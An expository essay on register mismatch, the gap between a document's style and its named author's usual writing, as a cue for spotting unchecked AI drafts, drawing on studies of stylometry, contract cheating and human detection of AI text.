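# Register Mismatch as a Sign of Unverified AI-Written Work

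## What register mismatch is and why reviewers look for it

Register mismatch is a gap between how a document reads and how a reader expects its named author to write. Suppose a colleague who usually writes blunt notes of three lines or fewer submits a twelve-page report in smooth, even paragraphs, with headings and bullet points throughout. Her manager has read her notes for four years, and the report does not sound like her. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he might have wondered who had helped her. Now he is likely to suspect that an AI wrote the report and that nobody checked it.

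In *When Our Words Stop Sounding Human*, the author and business executive Allison Carmen describes an email she received from a colleague she had mentored. Sent after a difficult meeting, the email was smooth and perfectly phrased but "didn't sound like her", and Carmen knew at once that ChatGPT had written it. She pasted it into ChatGPT and got the reply that it sounded like AI, though such a reply is weak evidence. She and her colleague needed months to repair the relationship. Carmen minded the lack of sincerity, and the accuracy of the email never came up. With a report, the more practical worry is that it may contain figures, sources and reasoning that no person has looked at.

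### The terms

The nominal author is the person under whose name a document goes out, even if that person wrote none of it. Unverified AI content is AI-generated material that the nominal author has not checked for truth or soundness. If the colleague let a chatbot draft her whole report and then checked every claim, she is still its nominal author, and the report is AI-written but contains no unverified AI content.

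The linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, including people's purposes in it. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are interacting directly, while news reporters use these less because they aren't addressing anyone in particular. People who write for a living use several registers, so a note and a formal report by the same person should differ.

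Voice, which linguists call an idiolect, is one person's habitual choices of words, syntax, punctuation and phrasing. Malcolm Coulthard, who brought the idea into British courtrooms, holds that every native speaker has an idiolect and that it shows in distinctive choices. The forensic linguist Tim Grant replies in *Text messaging forensics* that even if everyone has one, it isn't necessarily measurable in every text, and short texts may contain too little of it.

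Voice and register are also harder to distinguish than their definitions suggest. In *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, Grieve (2023) compared 130 newspaper columns by William Hague with 130 by Charles Moore, two conservative commentators of similar background writing for the same paper. He ran a standard authorship analysis, which counts common words, and a register analysis, which looks for patterns that serve a communicative purpose. Both analyses distinguished the two men by nearly the same patterns. Grieve concludes that counting common words can identify authors because they write in "subtly different registers". If he is right, what readers hear as a writer's voice is partly that writer's usual way of handling a situation, and it will change when the situation does.

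Competence level is the command of language and subject matter that a document shows or a person has. A document can show more competence than the person who submits it, as when a weak writer hands in flawless prose. It can also show less, as when a specialist hands in a report that explains the basics at length and misuses a term she uses correctly every day.

The baseline is the earlier writing, or the memory of it, that the reader compares with the new document. The manager's baseline is poor because it consists of notes, while the document is a report. Grant, in *TXT 4N6*, requires a comparison set of the same genre, so that an analyst does not compare text messages with emails. Some baselines are the work of several people. Roohi Ghosh, writing for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, points out that supervisors, co-authors and peer reviewers can change a paper until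 it barely resembles the first draft. An editor who thinks she knows a scientist's style from published papers may therefore know only the shared style of the scientist's laboratory.

Register mismatch is a difference between a text and its author's usual writing, whereas an AI tell is a feature typical of AI text in general, such as heavy use of em dashes. A stranger can spot an AI tell, but a smooth report would seem odd only to someone who knows that its author usually writes differently. A reader who knows that a colleague has used many dashes since school should not find them odd in her report.

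Many everyday judgments that a text is AI-written rest on a poor fit between the text and its setting. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed 74 high school and college students in Vermont and collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had used to mark pages as AI-generated. The students took neutrality and a lack of emotion as signs of AI, while the editors looked for enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Each group objected to what was out of place in its own setting, which did not require knowing the author.

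Readers who don't know a writer's work rarely cite a mismatch with that person's usual style. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examined marketplace reviews in which readers voiced suspicion about a book's authorship, and only one review (3%) mentioned a departure from the known author's style. Readers complained far more often of generic prose and shallow content. Register mismatch is therefore mostly a cue for people who manage, teach, edit or work beside the writer.

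### From a mismatch to a verdict

The manager's suspicion feels like a single perception, but it has four parts:

1. The report departs from the colleague's baseline.
2. The manager notices the departure.
3. He infers that an AI drafted the report.
4. He infers that nobody checked what the AI produced.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. The text may not depart from the colleague's usual style, because her own formal prose is smooth and structured or because she told the AI to write as she does. Or a departure may mean nothing, as when the manager has only seen her notes.

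A reader can also miss what is there, or never think of AI at all. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, had 647 Americans read an email in an imagined scenario and rate the sender. They began from a simple model of how a reader who is unsure should judge:

U = p × A + (1 − p) × H

Here A is the reader's impression of the sender when the reader knows that an AI wrote the message, H is the impression when the reader knows that the sender wrote it, and p is the probability the reader gives to an AI having written it. Participants rated senders much lower when they knew that an AI had written the message, so A was well below H. Yet participants who were told nothing about AI rated senders almost exactly as if they knew the message was human-written, so they effectively set p near zero. In the same sample, 46% admitted using AI to write messages in the past two weeks. The senders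 were imaginary, so participants had no real person's earlier writing to compare, and the result is more about whether readers suspect AI by default than whether they notice a change in a familiar voice. But even a manager who knows his staff well will not reach the third inference if he never considers whether an AI was involved.

Noticing a gap also does not show what caused it. An interviewer writing for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, was irritated when a man who had sent enthusiastic emails seemed bored in the interview. She attributed this to low motivation, but he later mentioned that he gives ChatGPT bullet points and asks for a friendly email. It is at least as easy to blame AI for a gap that has another cause. A helpful co-author, a company template or an extra week can all produce prose that does not sound like its named author. Two of the reviewers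 in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* accused books from 2018 and 2019 of being AI-generated, though these came out before ChatGPT existed.

The example of the man with the bullet points also shows that text drafted by AI may still have been checked. A machine worded his emails, but the points were his own, and he may well have read the emails before sending them.

A manager who concludes from a register mismatch that a draft is unchecked AI work is making two uncertain inferences, so the conclusion is less certain than either one. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five of the mismatches he notices come from AI drafting, and that four in five of those drafts went unchecked. His conclusion is then right 64% of the time.

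### Why good prose used to be evidence

Readers used to have good reasons for judging a writer by the writing, which economists explain with signalling theory, developed from Michael Spence's work in 1973. A signal is informative if it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it indicates. Zhu and Molnar apply this idea to writing: people trust a handwritten apology more than a text message because it takes more time and is harder to fake. Similarly, a report on pump failures used to take days to write, and a person who knew nothing about pumps could not write a good one. Clear, well-organized prose was therefore evidence of effort and knowledge. It was never proof, because people could plagiarize or hire a ghostwriter, but doing so carried a risk or cost money.

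Generative AI removes most of the effort of producing such text, and it also changes what a register mismatch suggests. In 2015, if prose didn't sound like its named author, readers would naturally conclude that someone else had written it, and that person had at least needed to understand the subject well enough to produce the text. With an AI draft, it may be that nobody has thought the content through. Reviewers who notice a mismatch now have reason to ask whether anyone has checked the work, where they once would have asked who wrote it.

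Researchers at Stanford and the training company BetterUp coined "workslop" for AI output that looks polished but adds little substance. In their survey, reported by Fortune (2025), workers estimated that 15% of the content they see at work is workslop. Canadian HR Reporter's *'We're becoming statistically boring'* covers a June 2026 survey of 921 US workers, more than half of whom said they had seen a coworker's personality disappear from their messages. That survey came from a calculator website and measures only impressions, but it suggests that many people now believe they can notice the change.

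### Markers and forensic linguists

University teachers were using this cue well before chatbots to detect contract cheating, in which a student hands in work that someone else has done, for money or as a favor. Harper, Bretag and colleagues (2018), in *Contract cheating*, surveyed 1,147 teaching staff at eight Australian universities in late 2016. Of those who answered the question, 67.6% had at some point suspected that a student had not written an assignment, and two in five of these had suspected it more than five times. The most common reasons for suspicion were their knowledge of the student's academic ability (70.6%) and language ability (62.2%), ahead of a match in plagiarism software (49.4%). So markers were mostly reacting to a mismatch in competence level between the student and the work. The survey could not confirm their suspicions, and the respondents were volunteers who made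 up about 7% of the academic staff.

In *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) gave 15 experienced markers 20 assignments each, six of them bought from cheating websites, and asked them to identify the bought ones. The markers caught 58% of the bought work and wrongly flagged 17% of the real work. After a three-hour workshop, they caught 82% and wrongly flagged 13%, though the fall in false flags was too small to be statistically reliable. Before training, 59% of their flags were correct, but that figure was high partly because 30% of the assignments were bought. In a class where 5% of essays are bought, about 15% of the same markers' flags would be correct.

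Those numbers do not measure register mismatch. The researchers had anonymized every assignment, so the markers had no baseline for each student and had to judge the work alone. Guidance from Deakin University (2018), which draws on an earlier pilot by the same two researchers, lists signs found in the work itself, such as theory from the wrong discipline and missing tables and figures. Knowing the students might have made the markers more accurate or more prejudiced.

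Whether markers are on the alert seems to matter a good deal. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith describe two small studies by other researchers in which markers graded bought essays without any warning and suspected nothing. One study used 26 history essays, and the other used two assignments shared among ten markers.

In a later pilot, Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen (2019) tested software that compares a submission with a baseline of the student's previous work, which takes too long to do by hand (*Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*). Detection rose by 11 percentage points, according to Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software*.

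Forensic linguists have made this comparison far more carefully, and with more at stake. Danielle Jones disappeared in June 2001, and within hours two text messages were sent from her phone. Coulthard's analysis showed that she was unlikely to have written them, and in December 2002 a court convicted her uncle, Stuart Campbell, of her murder, partly on the linguistic evidence. Jenny Nicholl disappeared in June 2005. Grant recounts that in her undisputed messages she tended to write "my" and "myself", while her lover David Hodgson tended to write "me" and "meself". Coulthard found eight more contrasts of this kind. The last messages from Nicholl's phone fit Hodgson's habits, not hers, and a court convicted him of her murder in February 2008. Both killers had tried to impersonate their victims. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) traces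 this kind of fraud back to medieval political forgeries.

Grant says that any such comparison needs a writer who is consistent enough across texts of the relevant kind, and distinctive enough to stand apart from the other people who might have written the disputed one. He also warns that an analyst who picks out telling features by eye may, through confirmation bias, pick the ones that fit what the analyst already believes about the case. In his work on the murder of Amanda Birks, whose husband had sent messages from her phone to disguise the time of her death, Grant therefore looked for a way of selecting features that another analyst could repeat.

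The manager with the smooth report has no file of the colleague's earlier reports and no sample from another possible author. He picks stylistic features by eye, usually after he has become suspicious.

### An informal signal

No rule requires the manager to compare the report with the colleague's notes. He keeps no record of the comparison and doesn't know how often hunches like his are wrong. Register mismatch is therefore an informal oversight signal, a cue that reviewers use by habit, outside any prescribed checking procedure.

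Even where a formal procedure existed, only 55.8% of the staff in the Australian survey who had suspected outsourced work said they typically referred it to the person responsible for academic integrity. Most of the others dealt with it themselves, such as by giving a warning or a lower mark, and 7.7% ignored it. Among those who did not usually refer cases, 57.1% said one reason was that this kind of cheating is "impossible to prove". Of the staff who did refer cases, a third did not know how many had been substantiated, and Harper and colleagues found that only one in four reported that a proven case typically went into an institutional database. Markers who never hear the outcome cannot count their false alarms, and they have no record of the outsourced essays they failed to suspect.

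Wikipedia is a partial exception, because an editor who tags a page as AI-generated can give a public reason. About half the tags that Morgenstern and colleagues collected included one. But between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of these reasons that named any feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%, as editors increasingly just linked to a community noticeboard. The tags also record only what editors suspected and don't establish which pages an AI wrote.

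## How AI drafts differ from an author's own writing

AI drafts usually read differently from what their nominal authors would have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for a report on last year's pump failures specifies the topic and genre but leaves open thousands of smaller choices, such as whether to use contractions and how to join two clauses. The chatbot makes these choices in much the same way for everyone who asks.

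In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, a linguist describes comparing essays by ChatGPT with essays by people and realizing that this meant comparing one voice with many. The voice differs between products. Karolina Rudnicka, a linguist at the University of Gdańsk, compared texts about diabetes from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. They differed much as texts by two human authors do, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*.

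### Where the default style comes from

Companies train a chatbot in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text in the same style. Developers then train it to answer questions and carry out tasks, partly by rewarding answers that human raters like. This second stage, called instruction tuning, seems to produce most of the chatbot's default style.

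The best evidence is from Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots). They took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from academic papers to television scripts. They gave a model the first chunk, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with what the human had written next. For Meta's Llama 3 models, they compared base and instruction-tuned versions. The base versions used grammatical features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions strayed much further. Model size made little difference to these patterns.

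The comparison uses only Llama, because OpenAI does not release the base versions of its models. Companies also don't publish their tuning methods, so Reinhart and colleagues could not trace any habit to a particular cause.

Several papers in *llm style*, an annotated bibliography kept by the study's first author, Alex Reinhart, help fill this gap. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) had base and tuned models complete the same medical abstracts and found that tuning shifts vocabulary towards words of Romance origin, which tend to sound more formal in English ("commence" for "begin"). When Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained an open model further with a penalty for length, it began to use some denser grammatical constructions. So part of the density may be a side effect of rewarding short answers.

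A model's default writing differs from the average of its training text. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models, and nearly 90% contained a name like Elias or Mara, a setting like a lighthouse, or a profession like clockmaker. These details are rare in the training data of the one model whose data is public. Further training can change the default. When Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained models further on a collection of tweets, most of the difference from human tweets disappeared.

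### What the default looks like

Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 lexical and grammatical features that Douglas Biber had developed for comparing registers. The largest departures they report for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, include these:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "The pump failed, flooding the basement." | 5.3 times |
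| "That" clause as subject | "That the pump failed surprised no one." | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "the replacement of the pump" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "safe and reliable" | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | "The pump was replaced." | about half |

Together these features make prose dense and heavy with nouns. Some individual words stood out even more. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Such words are unremarkable in a novel, but GPT-4o used them in every genre, including news and academic prose, where readers do not expect them. A classifier using only the 66 features mistook 4.2% of the AI texts for human ones and 9.8% of the human texts for AI ones. The models differed this much even though they were given a sample of the author's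 prose and told to match it. A draft written without the sample or the instruction probably differs at least as much.

These figures compare models with people in general. How far an AI draft departs from one author's writing depends on that author's usual style. Someone who writes grant applications already uses plenty of nominalizations, so an AI draft may resemble her own prose. The difference would be much larger for an author who writes sentences like "we swapped the pump because it leaked."

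*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Essays written with an LLM had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Pronouns became less common because impersonal argument replaced first-person experience. In a separate collection of essay revisions, human revisers typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. When models revised, even minimal edits raised the share of adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%. So a writer who does all the thinking and most of the drafting can still end up with a document that doesn't sound like her if she asks a chatbot to tidy it.

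According to the Reuters Institute, Rudnicka found that ChatGPT and the writing tool Grammarly both remove slang, contractions, colloquial language, passives and even the harmless phrase "in order to" when they review a draft. For the colleague who writes blunt notes, contractions and colloquial phrases may be much of what her manager recognizes as hers. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models asked to improve a scientific text often remove references too, which affects its substance as well as its style.

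Writers who use AI come to sound more like each other. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), several LLMs polished or rephrased human texts, preserving the meaning but reducing the differences between writers' styles. If everyone's prose moves towards the same style, the writers with the most unusual voices should change the most, and their readers should have the best chance of noticing.

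AI-written texts may have a more varied vocabulary than human texts when measured within each text, but a less varied one when measured across many. In the largest group of texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026), fully AI-written texts scored 191 on a measure of lexical diversity (roughly, how long a text runs before its words become repetitive), against 97 for human texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) looked at variety across many texts and found that humans use the larger vocabulary and vary their phrases more. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in its LLM texts and 870 times in its large human collection. A model can avoid repeating itself in one report and still use the same phrases in every report. If so, a manager who receives drafts from ten people can notice the repeated phrases more easily than one who reads a single draft.

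In *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, AI-assisted texts scored 99, almost the same as human ones. This measure may therefore not detect AI use when an author works with a model rather than handing over the writing.

### Which features persist in 2026

GPT-4o is now an old model, and some of the best-known AI tells have disappeared. In *AI Tells*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, Druck (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known AI tells in general 29% less often than human writers. A reader who relies on em dashes to spot AI writing will accept Astra's prose as human and may suspect people who like dashes.

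Newer habits have replaced older ones in AI drafts. Astra uses corrective framing, which tells the reader what something is not, 12 times as often as human writers do. Anthropic's Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as humans, and Gemini uses intensifiers 13 times as often.

*Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes how the agency extended the study to a newer Claude model. It compared articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 matched topics. Every model received the same prompt, with no instruction to imitate anyone or avoid known tells, so the comparison directly tests default style. On a measure of overall difference in word use, where lower scores are closer, Opus 5.5 scored 0.052 against the human articles, down from 0.064 for its predecessor. Even so, 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns appeared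 at least twice as often in its articles as in the human ones. In Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) update, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra's word choice is further from human writing than that of earlier GPT models. So there is no general trend towards human style that would make default drafts blend in.

The figures come from articles and may not carry over to other genres. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports on a preprint that found early signs that models overuse "not X, but Y" sentences in some genres and underuse them in others.

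Some less noticeable grammatical habits also persist. According to Reinhart's bibliography, Clark, Martin and Mahowald found in 2026 that LLMs still use verbs for living things with inanimate subjects more often than people do, and that most also string more nouns together and leave longer gaps between related words. Few readers would list these habits as signs of AI, but they may well find the text tiring. Emotional tone has changed from model to model. Mansfield and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's writing expressed more approval and admiration than human writing, while GPT-5's was emotionally flat.

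Nobody has found a feature that marks AI text in every setting. Georgiou (2026), in *What Distinguishes AI-Generated from Human Writing?*, reviewed 40 studies and concluded that cues often work within a narrow genre but shift with register and discipline. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, trained detectors on text from seven models, six kinds of prompt and four genres. The detectors were nearly perfect on text like their training examples and much worse on other text. The researchers examined 80 linguistic features to explain the failures. Some, such as the rate of passives, tracked accuracy closely in particular set-ups, but none did so in all of them.

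### What coarse measures miss

A classroom experiment suggests that a manager who checks sentence length or a readability score could easily miss AI use. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly allowed some students to use AI, mostly GPT-4o, and forbade it to the rest. A commercial detector flagged 6.6% of the text from students without AI, and allowing AI raised this share by 22.2 percentage points. Yet the two groups' essays barely differed on indices of length, readability and lexical diversity, and the essays from students allowed AI were no more similar to each other in content than those from the other group.

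The null result is partly due to averaging. Even in the group with access to AI, the detector attributed most of the text to people, because many students used ChatGPT only to explain concepts. The detector flagged 86% of the text from the few students who had ChatGPT do the work for them, and the indices might have changed more for those students alone. The experiment also compared groups of students, so it does not show how much any one student's essay differed from that student's own writing. In any case, the indices are too coarse to detect some changes in style. For example, a writer can change "and flooded the basement" to "flooding the basement" throughout a report without much effect on its average sentence length.

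Finer features help, though sometimes only a little. The regression in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* used a range of linguistic features and reached an area under the curve of 0.65. This is the chance that a model ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Measuring distance from a baseline

To measure register mismatch rather than AI tells, an analyst has to compare a document with its nominal author's earlier writing. Authorship verification does this, and a common version has three steps:

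1. Turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers that describes its style.
2. Calculate the cosine distance between the two vectors.
3. Compare that distance with a threshold, set in advance using pairs of texts whose authors are known.

For vectors a and b, the cosine distance is

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of the vector. The distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge.

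A simple hypothetical example uses only two features, contractions and participial clauses per 1,000 words. Two of the colleague's old reports have the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so the cosine distance between them is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Her new report has no contractions and five participial clauses, so its vector is (0, 5). Its distance from the first old report is 1 − 15/25 = 0.40, ten times as far.

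Real systems describe style with hundreds of numbers, most of which have no simple name. Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR, a neural network trained on Reddit posts to represent an author's style. To find normal distances between texts, they took Amazon reviews of about 700 words from 2,144 reviewers. They paired two reviews by each reviewer, made an equal number of pairs by different reviewers, and repeated this ten times with new random pairs. The mean distance was 0.1967 for reviews by the same person and 0.3713 for reviews by different people. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.2648.

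If a new review lies 0.31 from one of the reviewer's earlier ones, the distance is above the threshold and the verdict is "different author". At 0.22 the verdict would be "same author". The area under the curve was 0.96, so a random same-author pair is closer together than a random different-author pair 96% of the time.

The separation that Gupta and Ishihara report is very good, but the two groups overlap. If the distances roughly follow bell curves, it implies that about one pair in ten falls on the wrong side of the threshold. A result of 0.31 is also much weaker evidence than a result of 0.50, though both produce the same verdict. The threshold is also specific to LUAR and Amazon reviews. For the other five models the researchers tried on the same reviews, the best threshold ranged from 0.12 to 0.40. A company that wanted to check staff reports would have to set its own threshold, using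 reports of known authorship.

A large stylistic distance between a draft and the author's own writing suggests a different writer, who could just as well be a human ghostwriter as an AI. AI can't be ruled out when the distance is small, because a model may have imitated the author, but most of the models Gupta and Ishihara tested did this badly.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) place texts on Biber's dimensions of register, one of which runs from involved, conversational writing to dense, informational writing. For each dimension, they divide the average gap between AI and human chunks by a measure of how much two consecutive chunks of the same human text normally differ. A shift counts as large only if it exceeds the variation within a person's own document. Models mostly shifted towards the informational end, though by very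 different amounts, and they matched Czech style much worse than English, as Reinhart's bibliography notes. This method suits a test of models but would be too strict for judging a colleague, because two chunks of one document share a topic and a purpose and are often written in the same week, so they usually differ less than two separate documents by the same person.

### Student writing profiles

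In *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?*, Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues (2025) adapted authorship verification to estimate how much AI had contributed to a student's work. Their method combines all of a student's known texts into one profile, which works better than comparison with a single essay when the student's writing is still developing. It then calculates the difference between the profile and the new text for each feature, and a classifier uses these differences to predict whether both have the same author. They kept punctuation and numbers in the texts because the way people use them can be a personal habit. Besides the yes-or-no result, the method is designed to show which words and sentences depart from the profile.

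Oliveira and colleagues drew on essays by Swedish learners of English and on two sets of work by University of Melbourne students, 506 students in all. They trained a classifier only on human writing. To test it, they had GPT-4 answer the questions the Melbourne students had answered, and substituted its answers for those of other students. They report that the classifier could identify the discrepancies between the students' writing and GPT-4's, and they also tested it against GPT-4 texts written to mimic the students.

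The idea fits the problem well, but there is little evidence for it. The two Melbourne test sets contained 20 and 18 comparisons, and only about half of these involved an AI text. In the main test, GPT-4 wrote the AI texts alone, but the harder and more common case is a draft that a student and a model have both worked on.

### Distance without AI

A mismatch caused by a difference in genre, like that between the colleague's notes and her report, is especially easy to mistake for a sign of AI use. Formal reports and AI drafts both have more nouns and fewer pronouns and contractions than notes do. Her manager would therefore see much of the AI pattern even if she had written every word of the report herself.

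The distance between two texts by the same person also depends on their topics and on how consistently that person writes. No reviewer in Gupta and Ishihara's collection wrote twice about the same category of product, so the same-author distance of 0.1967 reflects a change of subject within one genre. For the 100 most consistent reviewers, the average distance between their six most typical reviews was 0.13, while other people's reviews could be as far apart as the work of two strangers. A threshold that works for the typical writer will keep flagging someone whose style varies a lot, which can have serious consequences for that person.

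Short samples add noise. Suppose a writer uses one semicolon every 200 words on average. By chance, about 60% of her 100-word notes will contain none, while a 2,000-word report should contain around ten. A reader who has seen only the notes could easily conclude that she never uses semicolons. Oliveira and colleagues discarded all texts under 25 words for a similar reason, and the answers in one of their Melbourne sets still averaged only 106 words.

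Co-authored work also leaves less material for a baseline of an author's own writing. In the software engineering course that supplied the other Melbourne set, six of the ten assessments were group work, so only four could show how an individual writes.

People's writing also changes over the years. Students gain vocabulary and skill, so a profile based on first-year work may make an honest final-year essay look suspicious. AI can even change how people write when they aren't using it. Contractor and Reyes cite evidence that exposure to LLMs has shifted spoken language towards words typical of their output. In written English, the Pew Research Center found in a sample of 490,000 web pages that words typical of AI, such as "pivotal" and "showcase", rose from 12 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 26 by January 2026. Em dashes roughly doubled, from 5.8 to 11.2. Much of this increase must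 come from AI text, but some may come from people picking up what they read.

An up-to-date baseline reduces this problem, but one that a university built today from take-home essays could already contain AI drafts, and later AI drafts would then match it. The Melbourne students wrote their texts between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the authorship of those texts is not in doubt. The software engineering students wrote one of their statements in a supervised classroom session. A baseline of such samples would keep AI drafts out, but the samples would be short and in a different genre from most of the work being checked.

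## How often readers notice

Software can measure differences between an AI draft and an author's own writing that no reader would notice. How often people notice AI text depends heavily on the reader and the conditions. In nearly all the experiments, readers didn't know the author, so they could only look for signs of AI writing.

### Readers who write with AI

The best results for human readers come from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. They took 150 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and had AI models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. They hired freelancers to read the 300 articles in batches of 60, each half AI-written. The readers judged whether each article was AI-written, rated their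 confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote an explanation. They received no feedback on whether their answers were right.

Five people read the first batch. Four of them either did not use AI or used it only for tasks other than writing. On average these four caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues went looking for more people like her or him, and ended up with a group of five frequent users, who read all five batches:

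| Who wrote the AI articles | AI articles the average reader caught | Human articles the average reader flagged | AI articles the majority caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 30 of 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 30 of 30 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 29 of 30 |
| o1-pro, humanized | 74.0% | 7.3% | 30 of 30 |

The majority vote was wrong about one article in 300 and never flagged a human article. Having GPT-4o paraphrase its article sentence by sentence made no real difference. Humanizing was a more serious attempt at evasion. The researchers paid the five readers to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, to write articles that would fool someone using the guidebook. The majority vote still identified all of these articles as AI-written.

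A manager usually reads alone, so the figures for individuals matter more. Across all five batches, the average reader caught 86.9% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. But one of the five readers, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, caught 93% of the paraphrased articles, 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and the o1-pro articles contained many of both. Another reader wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch.

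The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words like "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. One complained that every expert in an article spoke the same way. They didn't all look for the same things, which helps explain why the group did better than its members. Only one reader noticed the names, though 63% of GPT-4o's articles included someone named Emily or Sarah.

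The inexperienced readers often mistook any fancy word or neutral tone for a sign of AI, and they wrongly expected people to write more grammatically than a model does. Vocabulary could mislead even the frequent users, who mentioned it in 31% of their explanations when they wrongly flagged a human article. Vocabulary may be a poorer guide now that some newer models use the best-known AI tells less often than people do.

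The paper's title claims more than nine readers can establish. Russell and colleagues looked for frequent users by giving ten experienced freelancers a trial of five articles, chosen because most of the original readers had got them wrong. Five of the ten passed, and four of those went on to score at least 90% on the full first batch. So the results describe people who both write with AI and passed a test of spotting it. The freelancers who failed may still have been decent readers, since five hard articles are a small sample. Selection also inflates the GPT-4o figures in the table, because readers qualified by doing well on that batch. The other four batches used new articles and are a fairer test.

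### Text from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with models from 2026. The closest is a small blind test by Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* A student researcher from outside the project judged 120 introductions to linguistics papers. Half were the published originals, and Claude Opus 4.8 had written the other half for the same papers. The student judged 108 correctly (90%), identifying 54 of the 60 AI introductions and wrongly flagging six originals.

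Before starting, the student read a guide to the moves that introductions usually make, such as claiming that a topic matters and pointing out a gap in earlier research. The student also read a summary of how the models' introductions differed from the human ones. Human authors often skip a move or start somewhere unusual, whereas the models tend to cover every move in the standard order. The student cited this structure as a reason for 118 of the 120 verdicts, and writing style for only 15.

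The student caught all 30 of the introductions that Claude wrote from a prompt explaining the moves, and 24 of the 30 it wrote from a plain prompt. One briefed reader can't show how people in general would do, but the result suggests that readers can still recognize recent AI text by how it is organized, even if its wording offers few clues. Software is now far more accurate than most people. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

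### Teachers and examiners

Teachers did much worse in studies from the first years of ChatGPT. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave 89 trainee teachers in Germany four short English essays each, two by 11th-grade students and two by ChatGPT. The trainees knew that half the essays came from an AI. They labeled 45.1% of the AI essays and 46.3% of the student essays as AI-written, so their labels were no use for telling who wrote an essay.

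A second experiment used 200 experienced teachers, mostly from the UK and North America, who knew only that some of the essays were AI-written. They caught 37.8% of the AI essays and wrongly flagged 27% of the student ones. The quality of the essay made a large difference, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT for one strong essay and one weak one:

- Among strong essays, teachers flagged 64.5% of the AI ones and 37% of the student ones.
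- Among weak essays, they flagged 11% of the AI ones and 17% of the student ones.

The experienced teachers could therefore tell strong essays apart to some extent, but they seem to have assumed that weak writing came from students. TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?* notes that language teachers also tend to treat errors as a sign of a student writer.

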